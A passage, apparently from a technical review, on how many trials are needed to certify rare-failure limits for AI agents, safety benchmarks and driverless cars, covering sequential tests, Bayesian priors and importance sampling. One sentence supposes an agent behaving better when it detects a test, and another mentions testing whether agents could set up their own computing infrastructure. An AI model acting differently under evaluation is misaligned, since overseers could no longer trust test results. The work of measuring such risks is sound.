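The probability of *c* or fewer leaks is at most 5% if the true leak rate is at the limit, and at least 80% if it is the rate the company expects.

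When failures are rare, their number nearly follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number, *n* × *p*. If no leaks are allowed, the test must be long enough for an agent at the limit to leak three times on average. That average rises to 4.74 if one leak is allowed and 19.44 if 12 are allowed. With a limit of 0.1%, allowing 12 leaks requires about 19,400 requests. An agent with a leak rate of 0.05% will leak 9.7 times on average in that many requests, and has an 82% chance of passing with 12 leaks or fewer. Allowing 11 leaks reduces the test to about 18,200 requests, but this agent then passes only 79% of the time, so 12 is the smallest number that works.

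The table shows the zero-failure test and the longer test for several limits on the failure rate. In every row, a system whose true failure rate is half the limit passes the zero-failure test about 22% of the time and the longer test about 82% of the time.

| Limit | Failures per million at the limit | Trials, no failures allowed | Trials, up to 12 failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 | about 1,900 |
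| 0.5% | 5,000 | 598 | about 3,900 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | about 19,400 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 29,956 | about 194,400 |

The number of trials needed depends heavily on how far the system's true failure rate is below the limit. The next table keeps the limit at 0.1% and gives the smallest test plan that certifies the agent at least 80% of the time.

| True failure rate | Failures allowed | Trials needed |
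|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | about 4,740 |
| 0.02% | 2 | about 6,290 |
| 0.05% | 12 | about 19,400 |
| 0.08% | 121 | about 141,000 |

*CORE-RL* (2026) describes the same steep rise for a simulated four-legged robot. Showing at 90% confidence that the robot fails in fewer than 5% of episodes takes 45 episodes if none of them fails, but the number needed grows quickly as the observed failure rate approaches 5%. A developer who makes a system much safer than the limit therefore also needs fewer episodes to test it.

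Ivrissimtzis and colleagues prefer to allow no failures where tests are easy to repeat. They argue that allowing some makes it harder to tell a fault in the system from a fault in the test set, such as a blurred photograph. The objection has some force, but testers can inspect each failure and discard faulty items by a rule they wrote beforehand. A zero-failure plan cannot avoid the 22%. Fixing the cause of each leak and continuing the count does not help either, because the repaired agent is a new system and the clean requests before the repair tested the old one.

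### What a clean benchmark can rule out

Most published safety tests use far fewer trials than these plans require. Kaur applied the zero-failure formula to eight public benchmarks, fixed sets of test items that many developers share. A model that gives harmful output on 0.1% of prompts would get through the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT without a failure 73.1% of the time, and through the 520 prompts of AdvBench 59.4% of the time. Even on SafetyBench, the largest of the eight with 2,100 items, it would show no failures 12% of the time. For a failure rate of 1%, though, seven of the eight have the 299 items needed to keep the chance of false certification below 5%.

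Kaur assumed the failure rates, and the percentages follow from those rates and the number of items (0.999³¹³ is 73.1%), so they do not describe any particular model. Two of the eight benchmarks do not measure harmful output. XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit is best read as an upper limit on what a test with no failures could prove if the test were sound in every other way.

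Kaur also asks how far a result should change someone's mind. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the result if the model is unsafe by its probability if the model is acceptable. Suppose "unsafe" means a failure rate of 0.1% and "acceptable" means 0.05%. An unsafe model would have no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts 59.4% of the time, and an acceptable one 77.1% of the time, so the ratio for a result with no failures is 0.77. Someone who thought the two equally likely should lower the chance that the model is unsafe from 50% to 44%. Exactly one failure has a ratio of 1.54 and should raise that chance from 50% to 61%.

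At higher rates the clean run becomes the stronger evidence. If the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, a clean run on AdvBench has a ratio of 0.07. One failure has a ratio of 0.15, so it too favours the acceptable model, because an unsafe one would have failed about five times. For *n* prompts and an acceptable rate that is a fraction *r* of the unsafe one, Kaur finds that a clean run and a single failure carry equal weight when the unsafe rate is about

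ln(1/*r*) / [ 2*n*(1 − *r*) ].

With *r* = 0.5 and 520 prompts, the threshold rate is 0.13%. A single failure is more informative than a clean run below this rate and less informative above it.

The crossing point depends on the two rates being compared, and half the unsafe rate is a lenient standard for "acceptable". If the acceptable rate is 0.01% rather than 0.05%, the ratio for one failure on AdvBench rises from 1.54 to 6.3, while the ratio for a clean run only falls from 0.77 to 0.63. For rare and serious harms, where an acceptable model should hardly ever fail, one confirmed failure is much stronger evidence that a model is unsafe than Kaur's main comparison suggests.

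Under Kaur's rule for how much evidence to require, a regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01. With *r* = 0.5, reaching that ratio takes 915 prompts without a failure at an unsafe rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. If no one can run more than 100,000 prompts, then for rates below about 0.0014% even a test with no failures cannot halve the odds that the model is unsafe. Kaur concludes that for such harms the field should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

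A better way to get more evidence is to use a procedure that separates safe systems from unsafe ones. If a team of skilled attackers runs a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. With a passive set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean results to get the same ratio when distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. If the campaign still succeeded against 90% of unsafe models but also against 85% of acceptable ones, a failure would have a ratio of only 0.67. Five of those failures in a row would provide less evidence than one failure of the first campaign.

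Kaur made up these rates, and real ones are hard to obtain. To measure the 90%, testers need a model they know is unsafe. The customer-service company could plant a leak in a copy of its agent and measure how often the attackers find it. That estimate will be too high if the real agent behaves better when it detects a test and the copy does not. Testers must also count campaigns rather than prompts as trials, so a hundred messages from one attacker, each building on the reply to the last, count as one trial.

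### When trials share a cause

The sample sizes above assume independent trials, and a clean run is weaker evidence when the trials are clustered. Suppose the company reaches 3,000 requests by phrasing each of 300 scenarios in ten ways, and the agent leaks on 0.1% of scenarios regardless of phrasing. The agent then passes with probability 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%, but the company believes the probability is 5% because it treats all 3,000 requests as independent.

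A shared cause can also lie outside the test items. Suppose a fault in the agent's database appears on one day in 100 and makes the agent leak on 10% of that day's requests, so that the average leak rate is 0.1%. If the company runs all 2,995 requests on a single day, the agent has about a 99% chance of passing. Running 30 requests on each of 100 days lowers that chance to 38%, and lowering it to 5% would require running only one request a day. Car makers face the same difficulty. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the international standard ISO 21448 treats false alarms of automatic emergency brakes with a Poisson model, which assumes a constant rate and independent events.

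*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) shows that a small sample can miss rare events entirely. Mao had three language models call a software tool repeatedly and made some of the calls fail at random, at rates from 20% down to 0.01%, to test whether the models would explain a failure at greater length as failures became rarer. At the three lowest rates, 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.01%, the design had 90 combinations of model and set-up with 50 calls each, and none of the calls failed. An early version of the analysis therefore seemed to show the models' explanations collapsing at very low rates, much as Mao had predicted, but there had been no failures to explain. Mao then forced one failure into each of the 90 runs, and models that had to comment at once wrote 17 to 19 words on average.

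A run of 50 calls at a failure rate of 0.1% has a 95% chance of containing no failures, so each run without a failure was unremarkable. If all 90 runs were independent, the chance that none would contain a failure was only 9%. But Mao had used the same random seed for every run at a given rate. If those runs drew the same sequence of outcomes, the 30 runs at each rate gave no more information than one run, and the chance of seeing no failures in all 90 was 92%.

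Published results do not always make clear what counts as a trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 harmful prompts drew a response worse than a standard refusal. If the prompts are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the developers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. A user receives a single response, and readers cannot compute the failure rate for single responses from the published figures.

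The same clean record can also support very different claims about repeated attempts. Some evaluations ask whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure, and start the agent from a prepared point before each step. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalyse a published test in which two Gemini models never succeeded in ten tries at each of four steps. At 97.5% confidence, forty unsuccessful tries are compatible with a success rate of 8.8% per step, because 0.912⁴⁰ is 2.5%. What follows for real use depends on the cost of a mistake:

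- If every mistake sends the agent back to the beginning, it must complete four steps in a row, which has a probability of about 0.006% each time it starts. The record then keeps the chance of completing the task below 1% for at least 169 attempts at single steps.
- If the agent keeps the steps it has completed, the record covers only ten attempts.

Both figures assume that the chance of success at each step is no higher than in the test, whatever happened at earlier steps. A shared cause can break this assumption. If some hidden condition lets an agent succeed at every step in 8.8% of its campaigns and at none in the rest, it completes a two-step task 8.8% of the time, whereas multiplying the two steps' success rates would give 0.8%.

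### Stopping a test early

Testing is expensive. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, estimates that running 50 scenarios 100 times each costs $25,000 to $75,000 if each run of an agent costs $5 to $15. Testers therefore like to watch the results as they arrive, but stopping as soon as the results look good raises the risk of false certification.

Suppose the company recalculates its exact 95% upper bound after every request and certifies the agent as soon as the bound falls to 0.1%. This can happen after 2,995 requests with no leak, after about 4,740 with one, after about 6,290 with two, and so on. At each of these points, an agent with a true leak rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of having few enough leaks to pass. Because it needs to pass only once, its total chance of certification is 7.6% by the second point and 12.8% by the sixth, after about 10,500 requests. If the company kept testing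 indefinitely, the chance would approach 100%.

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets testers look after every trial without this inflation. It uses the likelihood ratio, here turned upside down so that high values favour safety. With a limit of 0.1% and an expected rate of 0.05%, the ratio after *k* leaks in *n* requests is

(0.0005/0.001)ᵏ × (0.9995/0.999)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

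The likelihood ratio starts at 1, rises by about 0.05% with every clean request and halves with every leak. For error risks of 5% and 20%, testers using Wald's rule certify the agent when the ratio reaches 0.80/0.05 = 16 and refuse certification when it falls to 0.20/0.95 ≈ 0.21. They continue testing while the ratio is between these values.

The rule works because, for an agent right at the limit, the ratio averages exactly 1 after any number of requests. Since the ratio can never be negative, it cannot often become large, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however many times the company checks. Wald's threshold is slightly lower because some tests end in refusal before the ratio can recover. His error rates are close approximations, so a company that wants a strict 5% guarantee can use 20 instead.

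An agent with no leaks passes after about 5,540 requests, and each leak adds about 1,390 more. Three leaks in the first 1,040 requests are enough to fail it. The fixed plan with the same risks takes 19,400 requests. By Wald's formulas, the sequential test takes on average about 12,400 requests (36% fewer) for an agent with a leak rate of 0.05%, and about 6,900 (64% fewer) for an agent at the limit.

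Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, report a similar reduction, with their sequential test needing up to 40% fewer trials on average when a model lacks the capability. They also examined published evaluations that had reported no dangerous capability and found several too small to support the thresholds in the policy claims made from them. Bhardwaj reports a larger reduction, 78%, in tests of whether an update has made an agent worse. Those tests are used to detect much larger changes in the success rate, such as a drop of ten percentage points, so the 78% figure doesn't show how many fewer trials would be needed when failures are rare.

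The savings are averages, and an unlucky run can last longer than the fixed test would have. The result also depends on the expected rate the company chooses. If it had chosen 0.01% instead of 0.05%, an agent with no leaks would pass after about 3,080 requests, but each leak would add about 2,560 more, and an agent with a true rate of 0.05% would usually fail. The company must therefore choose the expected rate, like the limit, before the test begins.

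Testers who want a running estimate rather than a verdict can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once in, say, 95% of experiments. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) recommends them for checking explanations of how a model works internally, where researchers often look at the results after 100, 500 and 1,000 trials. Some versions are too wide for rare failures. The one in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a margin of

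√[ ln( 2 log₂(2*n*) / 0.05 ) / 2*n* ]

to the observed rate. This margin shrinks with the square root of *n*, whereas the rule of three shrinks with *n* itself. Certifying a limit of 0.1% with no failures would take about 3.4 million trials. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds its sequences from likelihood ratios and from bets against each candidate value, which is closer to Wald's method and better suited to small rates.

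Other stopping rules depend only on precision. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that ends a test once the Bayesian interval is narrow enough. In nine trial evaluations of about 2,000 runs each, it would have cut the number of runs by between 57% and 97% and changed the scores by 0.006 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. To avoid stopping before a rare event has had time to occur, the tool treats the interval as five times as wide as it is when the observed success rate is below 1%. The nine evaluations did not test this safeguard, because their lowest score was about 5%, but Pilditch examined it separately.

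The target width in those evaluations was five percentage points, which is narrow enough for a test of ability but too wide to check a limit of 0.1%. In a simplified calculation with a uniform prior, a run without failures reaches that width after about 80 trials, or about 420 with the safeguard. An agent that leaks on 0.1% of requests would have a 66% chance of completing 420 requests without a leak.

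## Can experience in use show that a physical AI system is safe?

A limit of one failure in 1,000 trials would be hopelessly lax for a car, if each mile is a trial and a failure is a death. In the United States in 2013, 32,719 people died in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they do no worse. Putting the human rate into the zero-failure formula gives

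*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles without a death.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer, unless they are better by a wide margin. If *H* is the human rate and the cars' true rate is lower by a fraction *A*, the mileage needed for 95% confidence and 80% power is about

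*n* = (1 − *A*)*H* × [ (1.645 + 0.842) / (*A* × *H*) ]².

This comes to 11 billion miles for cars with 20% fewer deaths and 215 billion miles for cars with 5% fewer. The 100 cars would need nearly 10,000 years to drive the larger distance. Less serious outcomes are far easier to test because they are more common.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no failures | Miles needed to show a 20% improvement |
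|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The formula for showing an improvement assumes a bell curve, so it fails when the expected number of deaths is small. For cars with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, an exact test that allows at most two deaths needs about 580 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also warn that the human death rate changes over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 per 100 million miles. They conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before selling the cars.

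### The same obstacle in aircraft software

Engineers had reached a similar conclusion about software for aircraft and nuclear reactors two decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once every 10 billion hours on average. Testing one copy until it failed would take an average of 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years.

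Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement can still take too long to show that a program is reliable enough. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% over six rounds of repairs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but finding the last of the 23 bugs alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing takes less time for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly. A program that handles one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need about 1.3 years.

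Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also considered other evidence, including the structure of the design and the quality of the engineering. Combining this evidence with test results supports stronger claims than testing alone, but in their view it does not support claims as strong as one failure in a billion hours. Under a uniform prior, a system that has run for *n* hours without a failure has only about an even chance of running another *n* hours without one.

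### Adding a prior belief

Before a self-driving car reaches the road, its developers have simulation results and perhaps a proof that a simple back-up system will bring it to a safe stop. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with road miles, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution. When the data contain no failures, the shape of that distribution can largely determine the conclusion.

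Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for much less. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, needs only a partial belief such as

Pr( *p* ≤ *ε* ) = *θ*,

where *p* is the probability of a fatal event per mile, *ε* is the rate the developers were aiming for, and *θ* is the assessor's confidence that they achieved it. Infinitely many priors fit this statement. The method takes whichever of them gives the least support to the claim that *p* is below the limit *L*.

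After *n* miles without a death, the worst prior has only two points. It puts the whole of *θ* at *ε*, the highest rate that still meets the target. It puts the remaining 1 − *θ* just above *L*, because an unsafe car is most likely to get through the test when it is only slightly too dangerous. Bayes' theorem then gives a guaranteed minimum:

Pr( *p* ≤ *L* | no deaths in *n* miles ) ≥ *θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [ *θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *L*)ⁿ ].

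Suppose the limit is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the target is a rate 100 times lower, and the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets the target. The odds in its favour start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the clean miles must multiply the odds by 19/9, or 2.11. That takes

*n* ≈ ln 2.11 / (*L* − *ε*) = 0.747 / 0.0000000108 ≈ 69 million miles,

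a quarter of the RAND figure. The saving depends entirely on the starting belief.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the target | Miles without a death for 95% confidence in the human rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

The two mileages support different statements because RAND's 95% is a confidence level and the Bayesian 95% is a probability that depends on the assessor's belief.

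Critics can fairly ask where a prior confidence of 90% would come from. Before the road test begins, the assessor must already be 90% confident that the car meets the target, which in this example is one death in about 9 billion miles. The 69 million test miles then raise confidence only from 90% to 95%, and only in the much weaker claim that the car is as safe as a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing *θ* on the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. Such a record may exist for a simple emergency stop, but it is short for driving software that learned from data. The method does require the assessor to state the prior confidence explicitly, so a regulator who finds 90% too high can use 80% instead and require 144 million miles.

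The required mileage also becomes very sensitive to the prior once someone dies. Zhao and colleagues add a floor to the prior, a failure rate below which no car can go because tyres and engines sometimes fail, and set it at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. After one death, the worst prior moves the safe car from *ε* down to this floor, where a death would be extremely unlikely. By their theorem, this raises the requirement in the example from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. With a floor of 10⁻¹², it would be about 920 million. The choice between these floors changes the result by more than 600 million miles, and few assessors could justify choosing one over the other.

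The method needs little data when the limit is less strict. Suppose the company with the customer-service agent were 90% sure that its agent leaks on at most 0.01% of requests. It would then need 830 requests without a leak to be 95% confident that the leak rate is at most 0.1%, compared with 2,995 under the zero-failure rule.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles, with trained operators at the wheel. By June 2026 Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault. Its published rates and percentages imply roughly the following counts.

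| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Crash with an airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Crash with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Waymo computes the intervals for its crash rates with the Poisson version of the exact method. For three crashes, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Compared with the human figure of 58, this is a reduction of between 85% and 99%, if the human figure is exactly right. For its percentage reductions, Waymo uses the exact interval of Clopper and Pearson. Given the total number of crashes in both groups, Waymo's share follows a binomial distribution that depends only on the two mileages and the ratio of the two crash rates, so an interval for the share can be converted into one for the ratio.

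The benefit varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and seven with pedestrians, compared with 93. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes instead of 169, a reduction of only 48%, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. They had nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment against an expected 13, but the difference was not statistically significant.

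*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar overall result with older data. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers. Waymo had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for humans. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes, so more human data would barely narrow the interval.

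The study also helps to explain the front-to-rear collisions. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into them 40% less often, but the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates, 0.35 to 1.03, just includes 1, which would mean no difference. Estimates for categories with fewer crashes are too imprecise to show much. The ratio for crashes with cyclists was 1.19, based on three crashes, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's own figures, which cover more than five times the mileage, show 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists.

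Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo does not report them separately because, it says, it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles would be in 1.1 fatal crashes on average and would have a 33% chance of being in none. Over 271 million miles, it would be in about six on average, and only a count of zero or one would be significantly lower at the 5% level. A fleet with half the human rate would have only a 20% chance of a count that low.

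### Matching the human benchmark

These comparisons depend heavily on which human crashes they use. Companies had to report almost any contact between a driverless car and something else, whereas human drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes and more than half of all crashes. In the data of Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes. Counting all of them would give 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate of police-reported crashes instead of 68% below it.

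To deal with this, Teoh and colleagues read the description of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" for 25 of the 372 crashes and "maybe" for 39, and counted both. If they had counted only the 25, Waymo's rate would have been 88% below the human rate. Waymo makes the opposite adjustment for injury crashes, raising the human rate to allow for the 32% that nobody reports. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

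Location matters even more. Both comparisons leave out freeways, but Waymo also weights the human crash rate by where in each city its cars drive, since dense districts have more crashes. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues used the wider urban area, did not correct for unreported crashes, and got 1.27. Waymo's cars have a lower rate than either benchmark, so the finding that they have fewer injury crashes than human drivers looks secure. The statistical intervals greatly understate the uncertainty in the size of the difference, because they don't account for how the benchmark is defined.

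Some mismatches are harder to remove:

- Nearly half of the 64 cars in the independent study were empty when they crashed, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.
- The mileage data for human drivers do not record the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.
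- Human drivers include drunk and distracted ones. Beating their average is a lower bar than beating a sober, attentive driver.

None of this applies to other companies, most of which do not publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers all operators by comparing the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage data. If intersection crashes fall faster than crashes in general, their share of the total shrinks. But the mix does not measure how often crashes happen, so a company with an excellent mix could still have far too many crashes per mile.

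### Road miles and test scenarios

A fleet in service meets rain, cyclists and roadworks as often as they occur where it drives. Engineers call the set of conditions for which they designed a car its operational design domain, for example surface streets in certain cities without snow. That set says where the car may drive but not how often it will meet each condition. A failure rate needs both:

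*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … ,

where *w*ᵢ is the share of use that takes place under condition *i* and *p*ᵢ is the failure rate under that condition.

The customer-service agent's failure rate depended in the same way on the share of impostors among its requests. Testers whose sample has the wrong mix of conditions can still calculate the right failure rate by weighting the results for each condition by its real share, provided the sample includes every condition. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes recording these shares for a whole operational domain, including dependencies such as the one between season and temperature. The paper uses automatic trains as its example.

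Most developers of automated vehicles prefer to test by scenario. They stage dangerous events, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, on a test track or in a simulator, and vary the speeds and distances. This exposes the car to more danger in a day than it would meet in years of driving. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that a car may pass every scenario on a list without anyone knowing its crash rate on the road, because the scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur in traffic. Testers can work out the rate if they know these frequencies and how the details of each scenario vary. Importance sampling also uses weights of this kind to estimate the rate of rare failures from small tests.

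Without weights, developers may also fix the wrong faults. Suppose one fault causes a crash in 10% of encounters with a situation that arises once in a billion miles, and another causes a crash in 0.1% of encounters with a situation that arises once every 1,000 miles. The second causes 10,000 times as many crashes per mile, but developers looking for dramatic failures would find the first more easily. Old data from IBM suggest that faults that rarely cause failures are common. More than 60% of the faults in some of its large software systems were so rare that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of normal operation.

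The choice of scenarios can favour the car, too. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in the drivers' place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about situations in which people fail, but it cannot reveal situations that people handle easily and the software does not, because the set contained only fatal human crashes. The results also depend on the simulator's accuracy, so Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose to certify simulators by how closely their risk estimates agree with estimates from real driving.

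### What a software update does to earlier evidence

Waymo's comparison pools miles driven by every version of its software. About four-fifths of the miles date from 2025 and the first half of 2026, so most come from recent versions, but the total does not measure the safety of the current version alone. Miles driven by older versions are evidence of the current version's safety only to the extent that there is reason to think it is no worse than they were.

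Zhao, Salako and colleagues extend their method to this case. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence in the earlier example. How far version B must drive depends on the assessor's confidence that B is at least as safe as A:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles without a death for B |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
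| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of 1% therefore adds 19 million miles to the distance required. With 20% doubt, the distance is more than the 69 million miles B would need on its own if the assessor were 90% confident that B met the target. This is because the worst prior assigns that 20% to the possibility that A is nearly perfect and B is too dangerous, and A's clean record makes that possibility more likely. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

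For common outcomes, a developer can collect the evidence again for each new version. At Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a new version would need about 0.8 million miles without such a crash to show that it is no worse than human drivers, or a few million if some occur. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week. For crashes that cause serious injury or death, the new version would need about 14 million miles without one. For fatal crashes, at the human rate found by Teoh and colleagues, it would need about 136 million, which is half the distance that all versions of Waymo's software have driven so far.

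## Can rare failures be estimated from a small test?

A failure that happens once in 20,000 requests will probably not appear in a test of 1,000. Testers can still estimate its rate in two ways. One is importance sampling, in which they test dangerous cases far more often than those cases occur in use, then correct the estimate for the difference. The other is extrapolation, in which they measure how close the system comes to failing on each test request and use the near misses to estimate the failure rate.

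### Importance sampling

Suppose two customers share an address in 0.1% of real requests, and the agent leaks in 5% of those requests and in no others. Its leak rate is then 0.005%, or 50 leaks per million requests.

Rather than sample at random, the company devotes half of its 1,000 test requests to customers who share an address, and finds about 25 leaks. A plain count would put the leak rate at 2.5%, which is 500 times too high. The company therefore gives each request *x* a weight,

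*w*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*),

where *f*(*x*) is the probability of the request in use and *g*(*x*) is its probability in the test. The estimate is the weighted average

*p̂* = (1/*n*) × the sum of *w*(*x*ᵢ) *s*ᵢ,

where *s*ᵢ is 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise. Requests with a shared address make up 0.1% of use and 50% of the test, so their weight is 0.002, and 25 leaks give 25 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.005%. The standard error is about 0.001 percentage points. A random sample would need about 510,000 requests to be as precise.

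The ideal test would consist only of failures, in the same proportions as in real use. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so a single trial would be enough to find it. As *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) points out, nobody can build that test without already knowing the failure rate. In practice, testers approximate the ideal test by guessing where the failures are.

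### When the guess is wrong

An error in the weights directly affects the estimate. If customers share an address in 1% of requests rather than the assumed 0.1%, the true leak rate is 0.05%, ten times the company's estimate.

A failure region that the company doesn't know about is harder to notice. Suppose the agent also leaks in 20% of requests about recently merged accounts, which make up another 0.1% of use. The true leak rate is now 0.025%. Few, if any, of the 500 ordinary requests in the test will involve merged accounts, and there is a 90% chance that the 500 produce no leaks. In that case, the company still reports 0.005%, a fifth of the true rate, with the same small standard error. In the other 10% of tests, a leak turns up with a weight of about 2 and pushes the estimate to 0.2% or more, at least eight times too high. The method is correct on average over many tests, but the company's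 single estimate will probably be far too low.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves a general version of this result. If the test distribution misses an important failure region, the estimate is too low, and the error that testers calculate from their data will probably still look small. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) shows that two standard automated methods of searching for failures can also underestimate the rate without any warning sign, even when the failure region has a simple shape. Its own method avoids this by assuming, roughly, that making conditions worse never turns a failure back into a success. That assumption is plausible for a car that follows another too closely, but requests in everyday language have no such order from mild to severe.

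### Certifying a braking system and a drone

Keeping some ordinary cases in the test is a partial safeguard. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) do this in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* to put an upper bound on the failure rate of simulated vehicles. DNV, an assurance company that took part in the research, describes the procedure as find, target and certify in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*.

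To find the failures, a statistical model learns from simulator runs where safe behaviour ends, and it chooses further runs near that boundary. To target them, the testers draw a share *α* of their runs from the predicted failure region and the rest from normal operating conditions. Because every normal condition keeps at least 1 − *α* of its usual probability, no weight can exceed *W* = 1/(1 − *α*). The cap makes it possible to certify the system with a bound that holds with confidence 1 − *β*:

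*p* ≤ *Z̄* + √( 2*V* ln(2/*β*)/*N* ) + 7*W* ln(2/*β*) / ( 3(*N* − 1) ).

Here *N* is the number of runs, *Z̄* is the weighted failure rate and *V* is the variance of the weighted results.

The first of the two systems was a cruise control that must brake in time to avoid hitting the car in front. The researchers had computed a set of supposedly safe speeds and distances assuming hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, and then tested that set with gentler braking, at 3. The true failure rate was about 0.845%. When the number of runs grew tenfold, the gap between the bound and the true rate shrank about tenfold with importance sampling, but only about threefold with random sampling.

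Importance sampling helped less for a drone that had to stay within a range of heights. After a million runs, it gave an upper bound of 1.38% on the failure rate, compared with 1.43% for random sampling. The true rate was about 1.37%. Some failures fell outside the predicted failure region, and the researchers drew only 15% of their runs from that region.

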